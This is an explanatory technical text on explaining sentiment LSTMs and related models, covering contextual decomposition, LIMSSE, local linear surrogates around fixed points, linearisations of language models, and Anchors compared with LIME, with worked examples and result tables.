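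The two parts always add up exactly to the LSTM's state, but this is no evidence that the division is right, because any division would do the same if the second part were defined as the remainder. The separation is also incomplete. In the toy cell, the share of "bad" is −0.48 after "not" but would be −0.76 with no other input. Murdoch and colleagues also leave the output gate undivided because splitting it didn't improve their results, so outside words can still affect a phrase's score through that gate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* points to another source of error in how the method allocates credit between the phrase and its interactions.

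Murdoch and colleagues first compared the word scores with the weights of a logistic regression trained on the same task. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a blank input), and 0.51 for leaving out one word at a time. On Yelp reviews, it was 0.52 for contextual decomposition and 0.56 for an older way of decomposing the LSTM's memory. The correlations show only whether the scores look sensible, since the LSTM may not use words the way the logistic regression does.

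Phrases gave clearer results. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "used to be" as strongly negative and "my favorite" as strongly positive, while the other methods gave "favorite" a neutral or negative score. Murdoch and colleagues then tested phrases from film reviews, using sentiment labels assigned by people. Each phrase made up between one and two thirds of its review and had the opposite sentiment to the whole. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, the gradient 0.61, leaving out words 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score.

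The interaction scores also distinguished phrases such as "isn't a bad film" from phrases such as "isn't very interesting", which a single weight for "not" can't do. The scores from leaving out words overlapped near zero, so that method missed many negations.

These comparisons didn't include LIME, although leaving out one word is the simplest case of the deletions LIME makes. The results also depend on what the score is meant to measure. Removing "favorite" from "used to be my favorite" might well make the LSTM's output less negative. A negative weight would then be correct as a measure of the effect of deleting the word, and contextual decomposition's positive score would be a reasonable measure of what the word contributes before other words reverse it. For "not bad", most readers probably want to know both.

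Later work has built on contextual decomposition. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) compares it with newer phrase-level methods on an LSTM that identifies relations in text. People ranked the explanations by how much they would trust the model, but an explanation can increase trust without being faithful to the model.

### Finding the word that mattered

Comparing these methods requires some idea of the correct answer. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, built two tests that don't depend on people marking important words. They argue that an explanation should show what the network uses, which may not be what a person would notice. Their example is the surname "Kolstad", which occurs 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network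 could well learn to associate the name with electronics, but the human annotator didn't mark it.

The first test used mixed documents, made by shuffling sentences from different documents and joining ten at a time. A network classified each mixed document, and each explanation method then picked the most important word for the class the network predicted. A method got a point if the word came from a document whose true label was that class. For example, if the network labelled a mixture as medicine, the chosen word should come from a medical post.

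The second test used sentences from Wikipedia, cut off just before the verb. The network had to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the verb must agree with "link", although "editor" is closer. When the network predicted correctly, an explanation method got a point if it chose the subject.

Both tests are imperfect. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparisons between methods more than the absolute scores.

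LIMSSE adapts LIME to networks that are sensitive to word order. It takes 3,000 random substrings of one to six consecutive words, runs the network on each, and then fits a linear model with one weight for each position in the text. Its main competitors were layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit in proportion to their contributions. DeepLIFT similarly divides the difference between the output score and the score for a blank input. Both need access to the network's weights.

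The table gives the share of points for the LSTMs and for gated recurrent units (GRUs), a related design with fewer gates. The LIMSSE and gradient rows use the network's raw score for the class.

| Method | Yelp mixtures, GRU | Yelp mixtures, LSTM | Newsgroup mixtures, GRU | Newsgroup mixtures, LSTM | Verb's subject, GRU | Verb's subject, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
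| LRP | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Deleting one word | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Random word | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Word before the verb | – | – | – | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |

On the mixed documents, LIMSSE came first in three of the four columns and was a close second in the other. The newsgroup result is more impressive, because a random word already scores about 0.70 on Yelp, which has only two classes.

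LIMSSE did badly on verb agreement. For the LSTM, it was barely better than always choosing the word before the verb, and for the GRU it was worse. The likely reason is that a six-word substring can't contain both the verb's position and a subject ten words earlier, so the linear model gets no evidence about how they relate. In one long sentence, LIMSSE highlighted every singular noun, whatever its role. This works better when the network predicts the wrong number and any noun with that number counts as a correct answer. In that case, LIMSSE scored 0.55 on the LSTM, close to the best score of 0.57.

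These results apply to sampling substrings rather than to LIME's usual deletions. A six-word fragment of a long document is far from the original, so LIMSSE mostly measures how the network responds to short phrases by themselves. This works well for finding words that indicate a topic, but poorly for finding a subject far from its verb. Ordinary LIME keeps words from all over the sentence and might have done better on agreement, though Poerner and colleagues suspect that removing words interferes too much with the syntax. Replacing a single word with a blank embedding, which leaves its position in place, scored 0.86 on the LSTM, compared with 0.79 for deleting it.

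LIMSSE's surrogate performed worse when it received only the LSTM's predicted label for each substring. Its score fell from 0.93 to 0.83 on the Yelp mixtures and from 0.67 to 0.44 on verb agreement. It is therefore better to fit the surrogate to the LSTM's scores or probabilities whenever these are available.

The ranking of explanation methods can change with the test. Poerner and colleagues describe an earlier comparison that deleted words from a sentiment LSTM's input in order of importance and measured the effect on accuracy. Blanking out words and gradient methods tied for first, while LRP and DeepLIFT did worse. The ranking may differ partly because that comparison treated the LSTM's gates differently when passing scores backwards, and partly because it judged the methods by deletion.

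For topics and sentiment in short phrases, a surrogate that needs only the LSTM's outputs can compete with methods that use its weights. But LRP and DeepLIFT were much better for verb agreement over longer distances because they follow the computation through the network's memory.

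## Replacing the LSTM's state updates with local linear ones

LIME and similar methods approximate the LSTM's output on a set of texts. Another kind of surrogate approximates the update that the LSTM applies to its internal state at every word. Its local region is a set of states around one chosen state, and it should be accurate whenever the LSTM's state is in that region, whatever text led there. A linear update is much easier to analyse than the original because it repeats the same matrix multiplication at every word.

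In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) built local linear surrogates for the state updates of LSTMs and three other kinds of recurrent network. They trained the networks to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and single sentences from film reviews. Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

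### Finding states that barely change

Let $s_t$ stand for everything the LSTM carries from one word to the next, with the cell state and the hidden state joined into one list. Let $F$ stand for the whole update, so that $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. A linear approximation is most accurate near the state where someone computes it, so it helps to choose a state that the network often comes close to. Fixed points are good candidates. A fixed point $s^*$ is a state that the update leaves unchanged when the input is zero:

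$$s^* = F(s^*, 0)$$

Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for fixed points by minimising

$$q(s) = \frac{1}{N}\lVert s - F(s, 0)\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of entries in the state. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the state and leaves the weights alone. They ran it many times, starting from states like those the network visits while reading, and kept every result with $q$ below $10^{-8}$. At that threshold a typical entry changes by less than 0.0001 per step, so these fixed points are approximate. They found about 500 for each network.

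A zero input is an embedding made of zeros, which doesn't correspond to a real word. But the average embedding in these networks was almost exactly zero, and using it instead didn't change the results. Another test checked whether the network operates near its fixed points. The network started from randomly chosen states from the test reviews and ran with zero input, and its state almost stopped moving within a few steps.

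### Why each word adds a separate term

A Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives that gives the best linear approximation of a function at one point. The update needs two of them. The recurrent Jacobian $J_{\text{rec}}$ holds the response of each entry of the new state to each entry of the old one, and the input Jacobian $J_{\text{inp}}$ holds its response to each entry of the word's embedding. Near a fixed point,

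$$s_t \approx F(s^*, 0) + J_{\text{rec}}(s_{t-1} - s^*) + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

Since $F(s^*, 0)$ is just $s^*$, it helps to track only the distance from the fixed point, $\Delta_t = s_t - s^*$. The linear update is then

$$\Delta_t = J_{\text{rec}}\,\Delta_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

Suppose the network starts at the fixed point, so that $\Delta_0 = 0$. Applying the update three times gives

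$$\Delta_1 = J_{\text{inp}}x_1$$
$$\Delta_2 = J_{\text{rec}}J_{\text{inp}}x_1 + J_{\text{inp}}x_2$$
$$\Delta_3 = J_{\text{rec}}^2J_{\text{inp}}x_1 + J_{\text{rec}}J_{\text{inp}}x_2 + J_{\text{inp}}x_3$$

and after $T$ words

$$\Delta_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_{\text{rec}}^{\,T-t} J_{\text{inp}}\, x_t$$

Each word contributes a separate term to the sum. In the real LSTM, an early word changes the gate values at later words. The surrogate uses the same two matrices at every step, so an early word can't affect a later word's contribution. Multiplying the sum by the readout weights gives a score in which a word's weight depends on how many words follow it, but not on which words they are. Without this dependence on position, the surrogate would be a bag-of-words model.

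### Turning an eigenvalue into a number of words

The linear update multiplies a word's contribution by $J_{\text{rec}}$ once for every word that follows. An eigenvector of $J_{\text{rec}}$ is a direction that this multiplication only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor. After $k$ more words, a contribution in that direction is $\lambda^k$ times its original size. (Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, which also rotate the state. For these the size $|\lambda|$ sets the rate.)

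To express this as a memory time $\tau$, write the decay as an exponential, $|\lambda|^k = e^{-k/\tau}$, and solve:

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

For $\lambda = 0.99$, $\ln 0.99$ is about −0.01005, so $\tau$ is about 99.5 words, after which 37% of the original contribution is left. A small change in the eigenvalue can change $\tau$ a lot. An eigenvalue of 0.999 gives about 1,000 words, while 0.9 gives fewer than ten.

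A word usually pushes the state in several of these directions at once. Maheswaranathan and colleagues separate them as follows:

$$J_{\text{rec}}^{\,k} J_{\text{inp}}\,x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \,(\ell_a \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\,x)$$

Here $r_a$ is the direction in which the state moves, and the left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the word's push is in that direction. A word can push the state strongly but have little lasting effect if most of the push is in directions with small eigenvalues.

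### A running total along a line

The Yelp LSTM's states on 1,000 test reviews occupied a small part of the available space. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. When an untrained LSTM processed the same reviews, the variance was spread over many more directions.

The 500 or so fixed points lay along a nearly straight curve that ran in the same direction as the readout weights, so moving along it changes the predicted sentiment. At a typical fixed point, the slowest direction had a memory time of about 1,000 words, the next two about 100, and the rest less. Yelp reviews average about 175 words. By the end of a review that long, about 84% of the first word's contribution remains along the slowest direction and about 17% along the next two.

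The slowest direction also pointed along the line of fixed points, an arrangement called a line attractor. A state pushed off the line soon returns to it, but a state pushed along the line stays at its new position.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then examined the effects of individual words, using the weights of a bag-of-words classifier to choose positive, negative and neutral ones. Positive words pushed the state one way along the slow direction, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had almost no effect. This held at fixed points all along the line. Because the slow eigenvalue is so close to 1, a word's position in the review also made little difference.

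So the LSTM mainly keeps a running total of positive and negative words, even though its gates allow much more complicated behaviour. The other architectures and data sets gave nearly the same result. One exception was a plain recurrent network without gates, whose state oscillated on the Yelp reviews. The result helps explain why a list of word weights often describes a sentiment LSTM reasonably well. It may not carry over to tasks such as verb agreement, where adding up evidence from all the words wouldn't give the answer.

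### From one step to a whole review

To test the linear update, Maheswaranathan and colleagues went through reviews word by word. At each word they took the LSTM's true state, found the nearest fixed point, and used the Jacobians there to predict the next state. They measured the error relative to the size of that state:

$$\frac{\lVert s_{t+1}^{\text{LSTM}} - s_{t+1}^{\text{linear}}\rVert}{\lVert s_{t+1}^{\text{LSTM}}\rVert}$$

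The linear surrogate's error was around 10% of the size of the state across many test reviews. This is a good fit for such a simple replacement, but the measure is lenient. Most words change the state only slightly, so a surrogate that just copied the previous state might also have a low error. Dividing the error by the size of the change would be a harder test.

When the researchers ran the linear update for many words without correcting it, small errors built up and its path diverged from the original LSTM's. The linearised LSTM also classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so they attribute the poor performance to accumulated approximation errors rather than to the limits of linear models in general.

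The reason is that the one-step test puts the surrogate back at the LSTM's true state before every word. Over a whole review, the surrogate has to start each step from its own previous output. Let $e_t$ be the gap between the LSTM's state and the surrogate's after $t$ words, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error of a single linear step taken from the LSTM's true state. With one fixed point used throughout,

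$$e_t = J_{\text{rec}}\,e_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_{\text{rec}}^{\,T-t}\,\varepsilon_t$$

This has the same form as the sum of word effects. The surrogate retains its errors for as long as it retains the words, and in the slowest direction that is about 1,000 steps. Suppose each step adds the same small error in this direction, with $\lambda = 0.999$. After 175 words the total is

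$$\frac{1 - 0.999^{175}}{1 - 0.999} \approx 161$$

times the error of one step. If the errors had random signs and partly cancelled, the typical total would still be about 12 times as large. In a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5, by contrast, even errors that all had the same sign would never add up to more than twice the error of one step.

The readout depends most on the slow direction, so errors along the line directly affect the sentiment score, while errors in other directions fade before they do much harm. As the surrogate drifts, it can also leave the region where its Jacobians are accurate, which makes each new error larger. Switching to the nearest fixed point at every word should help, but a surrogate that has already drifted may switch to the wrong one.

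A low one-step error therefore supports a claim only about how the LSTM handles the next word from a given state, and doesn't justify replacing the LSTM with the linear update for a whole review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a single linearised version, but still use the linear systems to explain how the network stores sentiment. This is reasonable because they check that the fixed points and word effects look similar all along the line.

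### How "not" changes the effect of the next word

A running total ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network handles "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) studies this in a GRU, a relative of the LSTM. Shuffling the words of the Yelp test reviews lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, close to the level of a bag-of-words model. Shuffling should not change the running total, so the network must also use some information about order.

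They found it in the input Jacobian. Its value depends on the state, so a word that moves the state can change how the network responds to the next word. The toy LSTM cell from earlier makes this easy to see. There "bad" adds 2 to the input gate and −1 to the candidate content, and an earlier "not" adds 2 to the candidate. Scale the embedding of "bad" by a number $u$, so that $u = 0$ is a blank input and $u = 1$ is the full word. The cell writes

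$$m(u) = \sigma(2u)\,\tanh(c - u)$$

into the memory, where $c$ is 0 after "is" and 2 after "not". The slope at $u = 0$ plays the part of the input Jacobian:

$$m'(0) = 0.5\tanh(c) - 0.5\left(1 - \tanh^2(c)\right)$$

After "is" the slope is −0.50, and after "not" it is about +0.45. The slopes have the right signs but only roughly indicate the size of the change. Replacing a blank input with "bad" changes what the cell writes by −0.67 after "is" and by +0.19 after "not".

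Maheswaranathan and Sussillo turned this into a way to find modifier words, meaning words that change how the network processes the words after them. They started the GRU at a point on the line, gave it one word, and computed how much the input Jacobian had changed:

$$\Delta J_{\text{inp}} = J_{\text{inp}}(s^{\text{mod}}) - J_{\text{inp}}(s^*)$$

where $s^{\text{mod}}$ is the state after the word. To get a single number, they squared all the entries of this matrix, added them up and took the square root. They did this for the 10,000 most common words and counted a word as a modifier if the result was above 0.1.

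The list included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", although the method wasn't given any words to look for. It also included less obvious words, such as "two", "poisoning" and "worst". Some of these may belong there, since "zero" and "five", for example, change what "stars" means in a review. Others may push the state so far that its response to everything changes. The cut-off of 0.1 was arbitrary, but they report that their results weren't very sensitive to it.

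Ordinary positive and negative words moved the state along the line, whereas modifiers pushed it off. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance among the states that followed modifiers. In the plane they form, negators such as "not" were on one side and intensifiers such as "extremely" on the other. Neither direction was one of the two that captured most of the variance in the network's states overall. An analysis that keeps only the directions with the most variance can therefore miss the part of the state that handles negation.

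To see what a modifier does, they multiplied $\Delta J_{\text{inp}}$ by the embeddings of 100 positive and 100 negative words and applied the readout weights. After "not", positive words became less positive and negative words less negative. After "extremely", both kinds had a stronger effect, and after "the", almost nothing changed.

The effect doesn't last long. When only blank inputs followed "not" or "extremely", the state returned to the line over 5 to 10 steps. Across all the modifiers, the average memory times in the two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 words. Even with the longer memory time, 31% of the push is left after five words and 10% after ten, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's description of the effect as lasting for tens of words seems too long.

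To test whether the network needs these directions, they also removed the part of the state that lay along them at every word. The GRU could still add up positive and negative words, but it no longer responded to "not" or "extremely", and its accuracy fell about as much as it had when they shuffled the words. Removing randomly chosen directions made almost no difference. This is stronger evidence than the linear fit alone, because changing the network itself produced the result that the explanation predicts.

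The initial state lies well off the line, in the same direction as an intensifier, so the GRU gives extra weight to the opening words of a review. Words near the end also count for more, because part of each word's effect on the score fades over the next 50 or so steps. Both effects are small. Removing the first changed the outcome for only 68 test reviews, and removing the second changed it for 20.

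A slightly larger surrogate can represent modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo let the input Jacobian change with the state:

$$J_{\text{inp}}(s) = J_{\text{inp}}(s^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big((s - s^*)\cdot m_p\big)\,A_p$$

Each $m_p$ is a direction off the line, and each $A_p$ is a fixed matrix. When this Jacobian multiplies the embedding of "bad", the result contains a product of the effect of "not" on the state and the input from "bad", an interaction that the ordinary linear update lacks. The formula reproduced 83% of the variance in the input Jacobian across modifiers with one such term and 98% with three. The formula also guided the design of better bag-of-words models.

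The detailed results come from one GRU, but repeating the main steps on an LSTM gave a very similar arrangement. A plain recurrent network had no clear set of modifier directions and handled negation badly.

### Learning when to switch

The surrogates built from fixed points need a rule for choosing which fixed point to use. The nearest one is an obvious choice but not necessarily the best. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) train a small additional network to make the choice.

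The method runs the linear surrogate alongside the recurrent network. The surrogate has its own state, $a_t$. At each step the additional network, $E$, takes the previous state and returns an expansion point $e_t = E(a_{t-1})$. The surrogate then takes a linear step using the recurrent network's Jacobians at that point:

$$a_t = e_t + J_{\text{rec}}(e_t)(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J_{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,x_t$$

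LEMNA has several linear models but no rule for choosing among them on a new input. Here $E$ provides that rule, and the expansion point can come from a continuous range instead of a fixed list.

Training adjusts all the parts together. It penalises task errors by either system, differences between their states, and expansion points that aren't close to fixed points. Because the penalty on state differences applies at every step of the sequence, it penalises accumulated error directly, which the standard method never does.

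Smith and colleagues compared their method with the standard one on two artificial tasks. In one, a GRU had to remember the latest signal on each of three channels. In the other, a plain recurrent network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. They measured the relative error between the recurrent network's state and the linear system's, on new sequences and across ten training runs. Because the standard method's errors grew so quickly, they restarted it from the true state at every step. Their method ran through each sequence without correction, and its average error was still substantially lower on both tasks.

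That result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the method can explain an already trained LSTM. The penalties change the recurrent network as well as the surrogate, pushing it towards solutions that a linear system can approximate. On the memory task, an ordinary GRU had stable fixed points with unstable ones between them, while the jointly trained GRU used eight fixed points, all close to the boundary between stable and unstable. Joint training changed the solution in this way even when it started from the weights of a trained GRU. On the adding task, the solution stayed much the same.

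A third test used recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements. The surrogate used a single learned linear system at every step of every trial and closely followed the GRU that generated the activity, so some recurrent networks apparently need no switching. The tests didn't include an LSTM or any text, so it is unclear how well the method would handle "not bad". The switching rule is also a neural network, so part of the explanation remains opaque.

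### Linearising a language model at one input

Recent work applies similar ideas to large language models, which are transformers. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) computes a linear map that reproduces a model's predicted output embedding for one input text with a relative error below $10^{-13}$, for models with up to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), had errors of about $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$ at lower numerical precision. Because the error grows as precision falls, it is probably almost entirely rounding.

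The method relies on each operation in these models having the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A$ depends on the input. Golden computes $A$ for one input and then holds it fixed. For example, some of the models use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x = 2$, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. Freezing $\sigma(x)$ gives the linear map $0.881x$, which matches the function exactly at $x = 2$. At $x = 1$, the map gives 0.88, while the true value is 0.73.

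The frozen map differs from the tangent that an ordinary Jacobian gives. At $x = 2$, the slope of $x\,\sigma(x)$ is about 1.09, but the frozen map's slope is 0.881. The tangent has the correct slope, so it gives 0.67 at $x = 1$, which is closer to the true value. For small changes, the tangent's error shrinks with the square of the distance from 2, while the frozen map's error shrinks only in proportion to that distance.

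Golden says that the frozen map is accurate only at the input where it was computed, and that the correct map a short distance away would be extremely different, so its region is a single point. The near-zero error follows from how the method builds the map, as LIME's perfect score does when each perturbation deletes only one word, and isn't evidence that the model behaves linearly nearby. Golden argues that the narrow range matters less for language, since real words occupy only isolated points in the embedding space. But deleting "not" moves the input to a different point, so the map doesn't show what effect the deletion would have.

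Ordinary Jacobians of single layers stay accurate over a measurable distance. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) tested 46 of them by adding scaled copies of an activation vector to the layer's input. It reports an error of around 5% when the added copy was less than a tenth of the vector's full size. A language model has dozens of layers, so small errors could build up across them, much as they do from word to word in an LSTM.

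Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) found evidence that a layer's linear map changes less than Golden's result might suggest. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, they report strong correlations between the same layer's Jacobians at different activations that the model can reach. The findings are compatible because Golden linearises the whole model and freezes parts of it, while Skifstad, Yang and Chou take ordinary derivatives of one layer at a time. Part of the correlation may arise because each layer adds its result to its input, so all its Jacobians share the component that copies the input unchanged.

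If one linear map has to cover many states, an average of Jacobians may work better than the Jacobian at any single state. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that averages Jacobians over many texts and positions. If the states follow a normal distribution, then under mild conditions the average Jacobian is the best least-squares linear fit.

The function $f(h) = h^3$, with $h$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, shows the difference between using the slope at one point and using the average slope. The tangent at $h = 0$ is flat, so it reproduces none of the variance. The average of the slope $3h^2$ is 3, and the line $3h$ reproduces 60% of the variance, the most any straight line can. The flat tangent is still more accurate near zero. The same averaging might give an LSTM a better single linear update, but that update would still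 add the contributions of "not" and "bad" separately.

Yan and colleagues found that, in an 8-billion-parameter model, the error of the averaged map was largest for early layers and fell as the starting layer moved closer to the output. A linear map that starts near the output has fewer non-linear steps to replace, as does one that starts near the end of a review in an LSTM.

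## Saying where the explanation applies

People usually want word weights so they can predict how the LSTM will classify the next review. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, warn that a linear explanation can be faithful near one input without showing where that neighbourhood ends. This is why LIME's weight for "not" in the "not bad" review was misleading for the "not good" one.

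LIME gives readers little help in working out the region where an explanation applies. Its locality weights decrease gradually with distance and never reach zero, so someone would have to choose a cut-off. The distance is also hard to apply to a new review, because it depends only on which of the original review's words are present. A new review that contained all of those words would be at distance zero, even if it also contained many others.

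In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues call this problem unclear coverage. Suppose that a user who has seen an explanation makes a confident prediction $u(z)$ of the classifier's label for some inputs $z$, and answers "I don't know" for the rest. If $U$ is the set of inputs with a prediction, then

$$\text{coverage} = P(z \in U), \qquad \text{precision} = P\big(u(z) = f(z) \mid z \in U\big)$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's label, whether or not that label is true. A user who trusts the explanation only for the text it came from has perfect precision and almost no coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues put precision first, since people who are often confident and wrong about a model can hardly claim to understand it.

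### A rule instead of weights

An anchor is a rule that replaces the linear model. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is that "not" and "bad" are both present. As long as those two words stay, changing the others almost never changes the LSTM's label.

A rule has an explicit region, so both measures can be computed for the rule itself. Let $D$ be the distribution of perturbations of the input $x$, and let $D(\cdot \mid A)$ be the same distribution restricted to perturbations that satisfy rule $A$. Then

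$$\text{prec}(A) = P_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big(f(z) = f(x)\big), \qquad \text{cov}(A) = P_{z \sim D}\big(z \text{ satisfies } A\big)$$

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. The method looks for the anchor with the highest coverage.

The invented "This is not bad" example has four texts, and the LSTM labels only the full sentence positive. If each perturbation keeps "not" and "bad" independently with probability 0.5, the possible rules are:

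| Words that must be present | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| "not" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "bad" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Only the last rule passes the 0.95 threshold.

A real review has too many possible rules to check them all, so the search starts with the empty rule and adds one word at a time. At each step it looks for the extended rule with the highest precision, which it can only estimate by running the LSTM on perturbations that satisfy each rule.

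Ribeiro and colleagues choose which candidate rules to sample with KL-LUCB, a bandit algorithm, so that the LSTM spends less time on poor candidates than it would if every rule were sampled equally. Bandit algorithms find the best of several options with unknown rewards. Here each rule is an option, and a sample scores 1 if the LSTM keeps its original label and 0 if it doesn't. KL-LUCB maintains a confidence interval for every rule's precision. In each round it draws one more sample for the rule with the highest average and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper limit. It stops when the first rule's lower limit comes within 0.1 of the second's upper limit.

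The method then keeps sampling the chosen rule until the whole confidence interval for its precision is above or below 0.95. Even if every perturbation keeps the label, a simple test at 95% confidence needs 59 of them, because a rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 would get through 58 samples without a failure slightly more than 5% of the time.

Adding one word at a time can go wrong if an early choice is poor. A beam search reduces this risk by carrying forward the ten best rules at each step instead of one. Whenever a rule passes the threshold, the search records its coverage and drops every candidate with lower coverage, since adding words never increases a rule's coverage. The search always ends, because the rule that requires every word of the text has a precision of 1. Each explanation in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

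### Rules in practice

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the defaults in the published code for text differ from this description. The code replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder for an unknown word, with probability 0.5, while the original paper describes replacing it with a similar word. The code also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because measuring coverage can be slow and often requires a collection of texts that the user doesn't have. This is a sensible substitute because short rules tend to apply widely.

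One of their examples is a positive restaurant review with the anchor "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". Its precision is 0.97, and 12% of the reviews in the data set contain all four words, which seems like a lot for such a long rule.

A rule can omit a repeated word that the classifier needs. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "good" and "service", and a review contains "good" once and "service" five times. The code replaces each copy separately with probability 0.5, so the chance that at least one "service" remains is $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 0.97. The rule "good" therefore passes the 0.95 threshold, and a reader would wrongly conclude that "good" alone is enough. LIME avoids this problem because it deletes all copies of a word together.

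Word order causes a more serious problem for an LSTM. The perturbations leave "not" and "bad" where they were in the original sentence, so the measured precision applies to texts with the two words in those positions. But a user would read the rule as applying to any text that contains both words, including "The food was bad and I will not return", which the LSTM would probably label negative. An anchor's region is much clearer than LIME's, but the stated region can still be broader than the one the method tested.

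Lopardo and colleagues also studied which words the anchor method picks. For linear classifiers on TF-IDF scores, they proved that an idealised version that checks every rule picks the words with the largest positive weights, after adjusting for how rare each word is. In experiments with neural networks on the same kind of input, it picked the words with the largest gradients, adjusted in the same way. For such classifiers, an anchor highlights much the same words as a list of weights would, and mainly adds a statement of the region where the explanation applies.

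### What a rule leaves out

An anchor gives a sufficient condition for a label but doesn't measure how much each word matters. In the invented example, the LSTM's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30 without "bad" and to 0.10 without "not". The anchor would be the same if both values were 0.49. It also doesn't predict the label of a review that contains only one of the two words.

Near a decision boundary, where almost any change can flip the label, rules need many conditions and cover few cases. Ribeiro and colleagues show this with a classifier that uses twelve features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It gave one man a probability of 0.57, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his age range, occupation, race and marital status. Few other people meet all nine, so the rule shows little except that the prediction was close. Ribeiro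 and colleagues concede that LIME's weights may be more useful in such cases, although readers could still apply them too widely.

### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation on three tabular data sets about income, rearrest after prison, and loan repayment. For each data set, they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted decision trees, and a small neural network. A simulated user saw the explanation of one prediction and used it to predict the classifier's labels on a separate test set.

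Users can easily tell when an anchor applies, but not when a LIME explanation does. One simulated user applied LIME's linear model to every test case. Another applied it only when the linear model's confidence exceeded a cut-off. Ribeiro and colleagues tuned this cut-off on the test set so that the second user's precision matched that of the anchors, which a real user could not do.

| Data and classifier | Precision, anchor | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchor | Coverage, tuned LIME |
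|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income, trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income, network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, logistic | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Rearrest, network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans, logistic | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans, trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
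| Loans, network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchors had a precision of 93.4% to 99.7%, compared with 65.7% to 81.0% for naive LIME. Once the cut-off was tuned, LIME had higher coverage in five rows and anchors in four. So LIME's linear models contained enough information to make precise predictions on part of the data, but the user did not know the right cut-off, which ranged from 67% to 91% and often varied a lot between classifiers on the same data.

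*Nothing Else Matters* had reported a clearer advantage for anchors, with better precision than LIME at every level of coverage. But in that comparison, the user decided whether to apply LIME based on distance from the original input. The later paper found this strictly worse than deciding based on the linear model's confidence.

Coverage is low for both methods. On average, a single anchor for the tree model that predicts rearrest applied to 4.8% of cases. Ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half of the cases, so a user who wants to understand the classifier as a whole needs a well-chosen set of explanations.

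### Real users

The user study had 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They predicted a classifier's output on new cases before and after seeing explanations, and could answer "I don't know". Two tasks used the income and rearrest data. The other two used a system that answers questions about an image, and its explanations were about the words in the question. Each participant saw LIME explanations for one task of each kind and anchors for the other.

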